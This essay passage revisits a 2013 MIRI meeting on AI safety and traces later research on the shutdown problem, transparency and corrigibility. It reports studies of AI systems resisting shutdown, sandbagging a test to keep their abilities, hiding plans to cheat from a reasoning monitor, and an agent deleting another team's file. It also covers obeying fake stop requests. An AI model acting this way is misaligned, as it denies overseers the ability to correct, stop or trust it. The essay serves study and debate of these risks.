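Today's AI agents work much as Tallinn described. An ordinary program gives a language model a task, runs the command the model suggests, reports the result and asks for another. Developers now also train models specifically to work this way. Yudkowsky gave a good reason to expect this in 2012, when he pointed out that a car doesn't ask its driver to approve each change in the fuel mix. Asking a person is often more trouble than it is worth. Karnofsky was right that software can choose an action without carrying it out, but that separation also made it easy for developers to add code that carries out the action later.

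### The malaria cure

People who use an AI only as an adviser are still in danger if they can't tell what its advice would do. Yudkowsky imagined people asking such an AI for a program to run a protein facility that could cure malaria. The AI supplies a working program that also contains the seed of another, smaller AI. The adviser doesn't conceal this, but its explanation is too hard to follow, and it labels that part of the program "malaria curing efficiency modulator". People run the program anyway because they want to cure malaria.

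Amodei didn't think people would need to understand the program, because at some point a world with the smaller AI in it would start to look different from a world without it. People could ask the first AI to predict both worlds, and reject the plan if they didn't like what it predicted.

Yudkowsky accepted that this might work, unless someone had prevented the AI from looking more than a year ahead. Steinhardt asked why anyone would do that. Yudkowsky said they might think an AI with no long-term plans was safer. In that case, one sensible precaution would have stopped another from working. Karnofsky objected that he was only questioning whether MIRI was worried about the right things, not proposing particular constraints.

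Yudkowsky compared the problem to a game of whack-a-mole. The moles are *convergent instrumental goals*, subgoals that help with almost any final goal. An AI trying to cure malaria and an AI trying to make paperclips could both use more computers, and both would fail if somebody switched them off too early. Designers can think of a fix for any particular subgoal, but he expected a hundred of them. He saw no way to succeed except by giving the AI the right values or finding "some kind of amazing solution" to these subgoals as a whole.

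Steinhardt suggested asking the AI what the world would be like in 20 years. Yudkowsky, answering for the AI, said that nano-machines would have consumed the earth, that humans were going to do it, and that all the plans seemed to end that way. Amodei said people could always shut the AI off. Yudkowsky replied that they would first ask what would happen if they did, and the AI would say that nanobots would consume the earth in 19 years. Amodei would have shut it off anyway, because believing that answer would take very high confidence in the AI's honesty. Steinhardt replied that using the AI as an oracle was already dangerous without such confidence. Amodei's malaria test has the same problem, because the predictions come from the same AI whose plan people are trying to check.

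### Amodei's view in 2026

Amodei still isn't persuaded by the argument from convergent goals, although he takes the dangers of AI seriously. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he warns that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*).

In *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, the podcast host Liron Shapira reads out Amodei's views on power-seeking. Amodei thinks pessimists mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for definitive proof. He objects in particular to the assumption that an AI must be "monomaniacally focused on a single coherent, narrow goal". More than a decade of working with messy AI systems has made him wary of predicting their behaviour from first principles. He says there is a decent chance that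 much stronger action will eventually be justified, but he wants stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger first.

Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at MIRI but was speaking for himself, told Shapira it was strange to complain that an argument about the future was not proof. He said an AI that ranks its options by how well they serve its aims will work better than one that doesn't. Humans already show that such minds can exist. He also thought Amodei was contradicting himself, because a machine that could do any job would have to be good at pursuing goals it had never encountered in training.

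Stewart is right that people can take precautions without proof. His point about performance explains why companies would want AIs that plan well, but not why such an AI would put all its planning into one overriding goal. Amodei's objection has some force there. But an AI can also do harm while pursuing a smaller goal, as the agent did when it deleted another team's file just to free up some space.

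### How hard is it to see inside?

In 2013, Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier. Amodei called this "the linchpin point". Karnofsky split it into two questions: how hard transparency would be and how much effort people would put into it by default.

Yudkowsky thought AI researchers had always looked for something that worked before trying to understand it. If understanding it was too hard, they would give up "and use it anyway, of course". He had once invented an example for a chapter by Nick Bostrom about a bank whose neural network turned down black applicants. The bank had forbidden the use of race, but the network used something else that correlated with it. He told the meeting that something very similar had since happened.

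Steinhardt thought the two kinds of work were more mixed together, because you have to understand a program somewhat to debug it. Yudkowsky replied that researchers would mostly stop once they understood enough to debug it or to put a neat graph in a journal.

Yudkowsky also recalled a time when people had admired neural networks because nobody understood them. Steinhardt pointed out that neural networks were still around.

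"They're still there but they lost, right?" Yudkowsky said.

"What? No, neural networks are the hottest thing around."

In 2012, a neural network had won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Yudkowsky answered that the newer networks had much less of the old mystique, and that people were now happy to have "theoretical justifications and transparent internals". Steinhardt agreed. Amodei took this as a hopeful sign, and doubted that the gap between current practice and what safety required was so wide. Yudkowsky compared it to the gap between existing charities and charities built first to be transparent to GiveWell and only second to be effective. He also thought more effort would not be enough unless AI turned out to be easy to make transparent.

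Steinhardt was right about neural networks, but he and Yudkowsky were both wrong about where AI was heading. The networks that came to dominate the field were far bigger and harder to understand, and companies released them anyway. Yudkowsky's general rule therefore held up much better than his remark about neural networks.

Amodei has since come much closer to Yudkowsky on this. MIRI (2014) summarised the view he shared with Steinhardt as that it "should not be too hard" to examine an oracle's internal state. By 2025 he was writing in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work" (quoted in Reece, 2025). He called this ignorance almost unprecedented in the history of technology, and wanted something like a very accurate MRI scanner for AI models. The essay begins by arguing that nobody can stop the technology but that people can still change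 "the order in which things are built". Researchers can now find signs inside a model that it has classified a situation as a test, but they are still a long way from reading its plans.

Many current models also write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, which is the nearest thing yet to the printout Amodei had in mind. But training can easily make this reasoning unreliable. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues described an experiment at OpenAI in which they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to hide its intentions and went on cheating. Yudkowsky had worried in 2013 that all transparency would have to pass through "some goal oriented process the AI does". In OpenAI's experiment, training had made the explanation another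 thing for the model to score well on. The researchers advised developers not to put strong pressure of this kind on models' written reasoning.

### Waiting for better tools

Karnofsky expected Friendly AI to be very hard. In 2012 he put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the design. At the meeting he said that without better tools the odds of success were "basically zero", and that even with them the problem might remain almost impossibly hard. He therefore thought it better to wait and study such questions in a future laboratory where "you're able to poke your AI" than in the "laboratory of pure theory" that MIRI had to work in.

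Karnofsky had told Tallinn in 2011 that MIRI's work was like trying to design Facebook before people used the internet. He argued that by the time anyone needed the results, a specialised AI could probably produce them far more efficiently, and that a "philosopher AI" might go over everything MIRI had done and quickly improve on it. Tallinn compared himself to someone with a terminal disease who would rather try to build a cure too early than do nothing. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that AGI would arrive within two decades.

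In the published summary, Yudkowsky answered that AI might develop faster, and be harder to control, than people would like. Once the tools were much better, there might be too little time left to use them. He also doubted that people could build AIs that were both safe and extremely helpful with these problems.

The argument about time depends on how long people have the AI tools before dangerous AI arrives. If the tools make safety research 30 times faster, a year with them is worth 30 years without them, and waiting looks sensible. But if dangerous AI arrives ten days after the tools do, they add less than a year's worth of work. Both estimates assume that people can rely on the results.

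Karnofsky was right about how powerful the tools would become. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and AI has since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Some systems, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. AI could now do much of the work that MIRI's workshops were meant for. Karnofsky's laboratory exists too, in that most of what people know about how AIs cheat, or behave differently when tested, comes from experiments on real ones.

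But mathematics is an unusually good case for him. A proof checker gives the same result no matter who or what found the proof, a point Yudkowsky had made at the start of the meeting. It can't check whether you have proved the right thing about an AI, and Yudkowsky had written in 2012 that most of the burden of safety rests on choosing what to prove. Much safety research has no proof to check, so people depend more on the AI making an honest effort, which they can't take for granted. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that some leading models deliberately did badly on an arithmetic test after reading that a high score would lead developers to remove some of their abilities.

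The same tools also speed up the development of AI, which leaves less time to use them on safety. Tallinn raised this in 2011, predicting that developers would use an early AGI as an extra programmer. Karnofsky thought they would do so only in ways that were clearly safe. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that AI might be only one or two years away from building its next generation by itself.

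## The shutdown button and who should work on such problems

Amodei proposed shutting off the AI that predicted nanobots. In the last minutes of the meeting, Yudkowsky turned that idea into the research problem of designing an AI that pursues a goal but has no incentive to stop people from switching it off. He offered it as an example of a problem MIRI might give to outsiders, and Steinhardt tried to solve it on the spot.

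Steinhardt thought known techniques might be enough. In MIRI's transcript he first describes a program that reads an input every thousand instructions or so and halts if the input is a 1. He said a programmer could add this feature to any algorithm without slowing it by more than a factor of two. Yudkowsky replied that the feature would belong to the machine the AI runs on, and that the AI would build itself a new machine without it as soon as it could.

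Steinhardt proposed an agent that gets as much utility as it can while always keeping its shutdown button. Yudkowsky asked whether it would keep the button but put a hand in front of it. His example was an AI that is trying to stack red blocks as high as possible and won't get as high if it shuts down. Steinhardt agreed that such an AI would block the button if it saw somebody reaching for it, and Yudkowsky told him to solve that problem.

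Steinhardt answered that this would first require progress on other problems, such as how an AI should reason about its own place in the world. He didn't think it was the right problem to work on yet, and he doubted that a rational agent with a utility function was a good model of real AI. Yudkowsky himself raised a further difficulty, that the AI should protect its button from stray lasers but not from people.

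### Paying an AI to stop

Suppose the AI stacks 10 blocks if nobody presses the button and 4 if somebody does, and the chance of a press is one half. If it leaves the button alone, it can expect ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7 blocks. If it prevents anyone from pressing the button, it gets 10, so it does that.

The obvious remedy is to give the AI extra utility whenever somebody stops it. The table shows what the AI can expect from each choice.

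| Bonus | Leave the button alone | Block the button | Press the button itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 10 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 11 | 10 | 12 |

A bonus of 6 makes the AI indifferent between stopping and working. With a bonus of 8, it would rather stop, and if it can't reach the button, it might do something alarming to make people press it.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had proposed making an AI indifferent in this way three years before the meeting. He imagined somebody sitting in a room with a finger on a detonator, and an AI that didn't care whether the detonator went off. Armstrong and Yudkowsky later worked on the idea together. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set five requirements for a utility function:

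1. The AI shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause one.
4. It builds other AIs only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

They then tested a version of indifference that recalculates the bonus for every action *a*:

> bonus(*a*) = expected utility of *a* if nobody presses − expected utility of *a* if somebody presses

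For the block-stacker this is 10 − 4 = 6. Stopping is now always worth exactly as much as carrying on, so the AI won't give up even one block to influence whether the button is pressed. But this also means the AI plans as if nobody will ever press the button.

Suppose the AI builds a helper robot, and giving the robot its own stop button would mean ending up with 9 blocks instead of 10. The AI leaves the button out. People will be unable to stop the robot, but this doesn't affect the AI's choice, because the bonus makes up for any loss. This breaks the fourth requirement.

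Indifference can also give an AI a reason to shut itself down. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an AI gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected utility from watching the toss is 5. The AI could also build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility if nobody presses it is 10, and the bonus gives the AI 10 after tails as well. The AI therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin. With higher stakes, an AI like this could take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown whenever it lost.

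Soares and colleagues also rejected penalizing the AI for blocking the button, because it would look for ways to interfere that the penalty didn't cover. They concluded that the problem was still "wide-open".

### The problem in 2025 and 2026

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein 2024) defends the kind of AI in the table's bottom row. If such an AI escaped control, it would press its own shutdown button and harm nobody. But an AI that shuts down at the first opportunity is useless, so its developers would have to keep the button out of reach while it worked, which would give it a reason to manipulate them. Goldstein argues that this problem is not so serious.

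The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed an AI that prefers one plan to another only if both would keep it running for the same length of time. It would therefore have no reason to give anything up for a longer run. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes experiments in which researchers trained simple agents to behave this way in a grid world where they collected coins. The agents did well in whatever time they had, but they chose at random between short and long runs, and would do so however many more coins a long run offered.

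*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises another objection, that Thornley's agent would treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. It also presents a way to modify any goal so that the AI accepts shutdown. The method meets four of the five requirements from 2015, and an extension deals with the one about building other AIs.

Thorstad doubts that the problem is as hard as this work assumes. He gives the example of his dog, which drops disgusting things it finds on the street when asked, even though it would like to eat them. He argues that a request to stop is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, so an AI that cares about people's wishes has a reason to obey. That seems right for an AI whose values are already roughly good. But Soares and colleagues had imagined an AI whose goal was to maximise people's inner satisfaction. That AI would want to know which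 drugs worked best, but would still resist anybody who tried to stop it drugging people.

Today's models mostly stop when clearly asked to. Thorstad describes a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that the next request would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

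*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted requests to stop into records of agents' work and let seven models check whether each request carried a valid digital signature. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of the time in three kinds of task. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B. Some models gave the block-stacker's reason for continuing, that the task came first or was nearly finished. When told that its budget was almost gone and that it must stop, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

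The signature matters because of Yudkowsky's point about lasers and people. In one set of tasks, Anthropic's Fable 5 complied with every signed request to stop but ignored 23% of the unsigned ones. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was much more willing to stop, but it also stopped for 26 of 32 fake requests researchers had hidden in files.

An operator could have ended the program from outside whatever these models answered, and the models had no way to stop it. Yudkowsky was asking about an AI that could prevent its own shutdown.

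### Is a description in English enough?

Yudkowsky brought up the shutdown button during an argument about how to present problems to academics. Amodei thought MIRI should explain in English why a problem mattered and what a solution would need to do, and that people were smart enough to work out the rest. Yudkowsky expected to have to solve about 80% of a problem before anybody else could finish it, though he put the figure for the Löbian obstacle closer to 50%. MIRI's summary lists Steinhardt as agreeing with Amodei, but in the transcript Steinhardt also says that Yudkowsky's approach would get more people involved, because a problem that is mostly solved is almost a free paper.

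The conversation about the button partly supports Yudkowsky. Steinhardt was able, willing and free to ask questions, yet he kept solving an easier problem before he understood the intended one, and even then he didn't want to work on it. But *Corrigibility* didn't solve half the problem either. It stated the requirements precisely and showed why some natural answers fail, which was enough for philosophers and computer scientists to take up the problem.

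MIRI was already finding out how many people it could attract. Its *2013 in Review* reports 227 serious applications to its workshops between June and December. MIRI considered 60 of the applicants promising, and 23 of those attended a workshop that year. It still had 47 applications to process. Only three of the 35 researchers who came to the year's five workshops held a faculty post. The workshops led to less independent research than Muehlhauser had hoped. Leading researchers most often complained to him that MIRI's work was not formal enough, or was so unclear that following it took more effort than they wanted to spend.

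Steinhardt had told him much the same on 21 January 2014. Muehlhauser blamed *inferential distance*, the amount of background a listener needs before an argument makes sense. He would meet a researcher who thought AI was 300 years away and had never considered the evidence. According to MIRI's published notes (2014), Steinhardt thought "cultural distance and communication distance" might be bigger problems. He suggested starting from badly engineered software and asking how to avoid unacceptable errors as people came to rely on autonomous systems. He thought researchers needed to see a "next core difficulty" that they could work on, and that they could do this without accepting MIRI's views on superintelligence, some of which he rejected himself.

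Muehlhauser had already drafted something along these lines, but he worried about how people would use it. At the workshops, people who treated the problems as logic puzzles could spend all day on work that was close to Friendly AI but didn't help achieve it.

In 2016 Amodei, Steinhardt, Christiano and three others followed Steinhardt's advice in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Most of its examples involve a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, switch off its own vision so that it sees no mess, or learn habits in an office that are dangerous in a factory. These examples include versions of Yudkowsky's smiling faces and context change problems that don't involve superintelligence. The paper contains little mathematics and no solutions, but many machine learning researchers took up its problems.

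Amodei was therefore right about problems that researchers can run experiments on. In 2013 nobody could run an experiment on an AI clever enough to stop people from shutting it down, so Yudkowsky had more reason to insist on a precise statement of that kind of problem.

### Special skills and cause neutrality

Yudkowsky also doubted that academics would do good work on Friendly AI even if they understood the problems. He said that people who proposed designs almost never asked how those designs could fail, whereas cryptographers routinely attack their own algorithms. When he was starting out, he went through about ten bad ideas before publishing one that was also bad.

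Steinhardt said his adviser yelled at him for not criticising his own ideas enough, so at least one academic had the skill. Karnofsky added that a field can have it even when its members don't. Yudkowsky agreed that researchers have an incentive to attack each other's theories.

Amodei thought the argument was circular because all the evidence that Yudkowsky had an unusual skill came from Friendly AI, and the group was still debating whether people should think about Friendly AI his way. Amodei asked for an example from another field in which Yudkowsky had shown this skill and others hadn't. Yudkowsky never gave one. He said he didn't care whether he was special. He had seen that other people were not making progress, and he trusted that observation more than any explanation of it.

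Karnofsky thought the main thing academics lacked was *cause neutrality*, the habit of choosing what to work on by how much good it does. If they became interested in Friendly AI for some other reason, he expected them to criticise each other's ideas as they do in any other field. Yudkowsky believed they lacked roughly five other things as well. Karnofsky admitted that neither of them could test his view.

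Later work on the shutdown problem is a partial test, and it favours Karnofsky. Academics have proposed solutions, and other academics have looked for flaws in them. Yudkowsky remained unconvinced, and in 2017 he complained that Armstrong had to dumb down a paper on interrupting AI safely before a mainstream journal would publish it. But that complaint is about journals, and doesn't show that academics are incapable of doing the work.

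### Research in the open

Karnofsky thought Friendly AI was too hard for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained himself. He thought it needed a large and varied community of brilliant academics, so MIRI should try to turn it into a field like string theory. Yudkowsky said he would like this plan much more if he could see a way for everybody to know how to build a Friendly AI without somebody building an ordinary AGI five years earlier. He thought most of the work was building an AI to an unusually rigorous standard, and that anyone could use that knowledge. Muehlhauser agreed that "somebody will do that". Karnofsky answered that people had sometimes recognised a technology as dangerous and agreed not to use it in certain ways until everybody was ready.

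Something like what Muehlhauser feared did happen. Amodei and his colleagues openly published a method for learning from human preferences, and it made chatbots into popular products. In *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), Amodei argues that safety research should be worth doing as ordinary machine learning, even for people who don't care about long-term risks. This approach lets researchers check their ideas against real systems, but their successes also tend to make AI more useful.

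MIRI instead made its new research secret by default in 2018. Two years later it said this research had largely failed.

Karnofsky funded the programme despite his doubts about it. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, which he was then running, reviewed MIRI's mathematical research, found limited progress, and tentatively judged that the work had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might support. It gave MIRI $500,000 anyway. The next year it awarded $3.75 million over three years, partly because an outside reviewer was impressed by MIRI's work on assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims.

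In 2023 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. It now wants governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems far better. Yudkowsky and Soares also think humanity should find ways to make people smarter before attempting the technical problem. MIRI has returned to the outreach it gave up in 2013, and is asking for the kind of agreement that Karnofsky described and Yudkowsky doubted at the time.

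### Do people rally behind safety?

Karnofsky said it was "not that hard" to get powerful people to support caution once a technology had military implications. Amodei pointed out that NASA took asteroids seriously, and that the Pentagon's research agency had turned down some work in synthetic biology because of safety concerns. Yudkowsky recalled that Leo Szilard had got Einstein to write to President Roosevelt about nuclear chain reactions, but doubted that such a letter would still work. He thought governments could just about understand that biotechnology was dangerous, but that AI was "just beyond them".

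He underestimated how much attention AI would get. In December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had made voluntary commitments to the White House to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The same month, *The strongest AI bills yet*, in the AI policy publication Transformer, described three major proposals in Congress for regulating the most advanced AI. Each would let the government block dangerous models, but none has become law.
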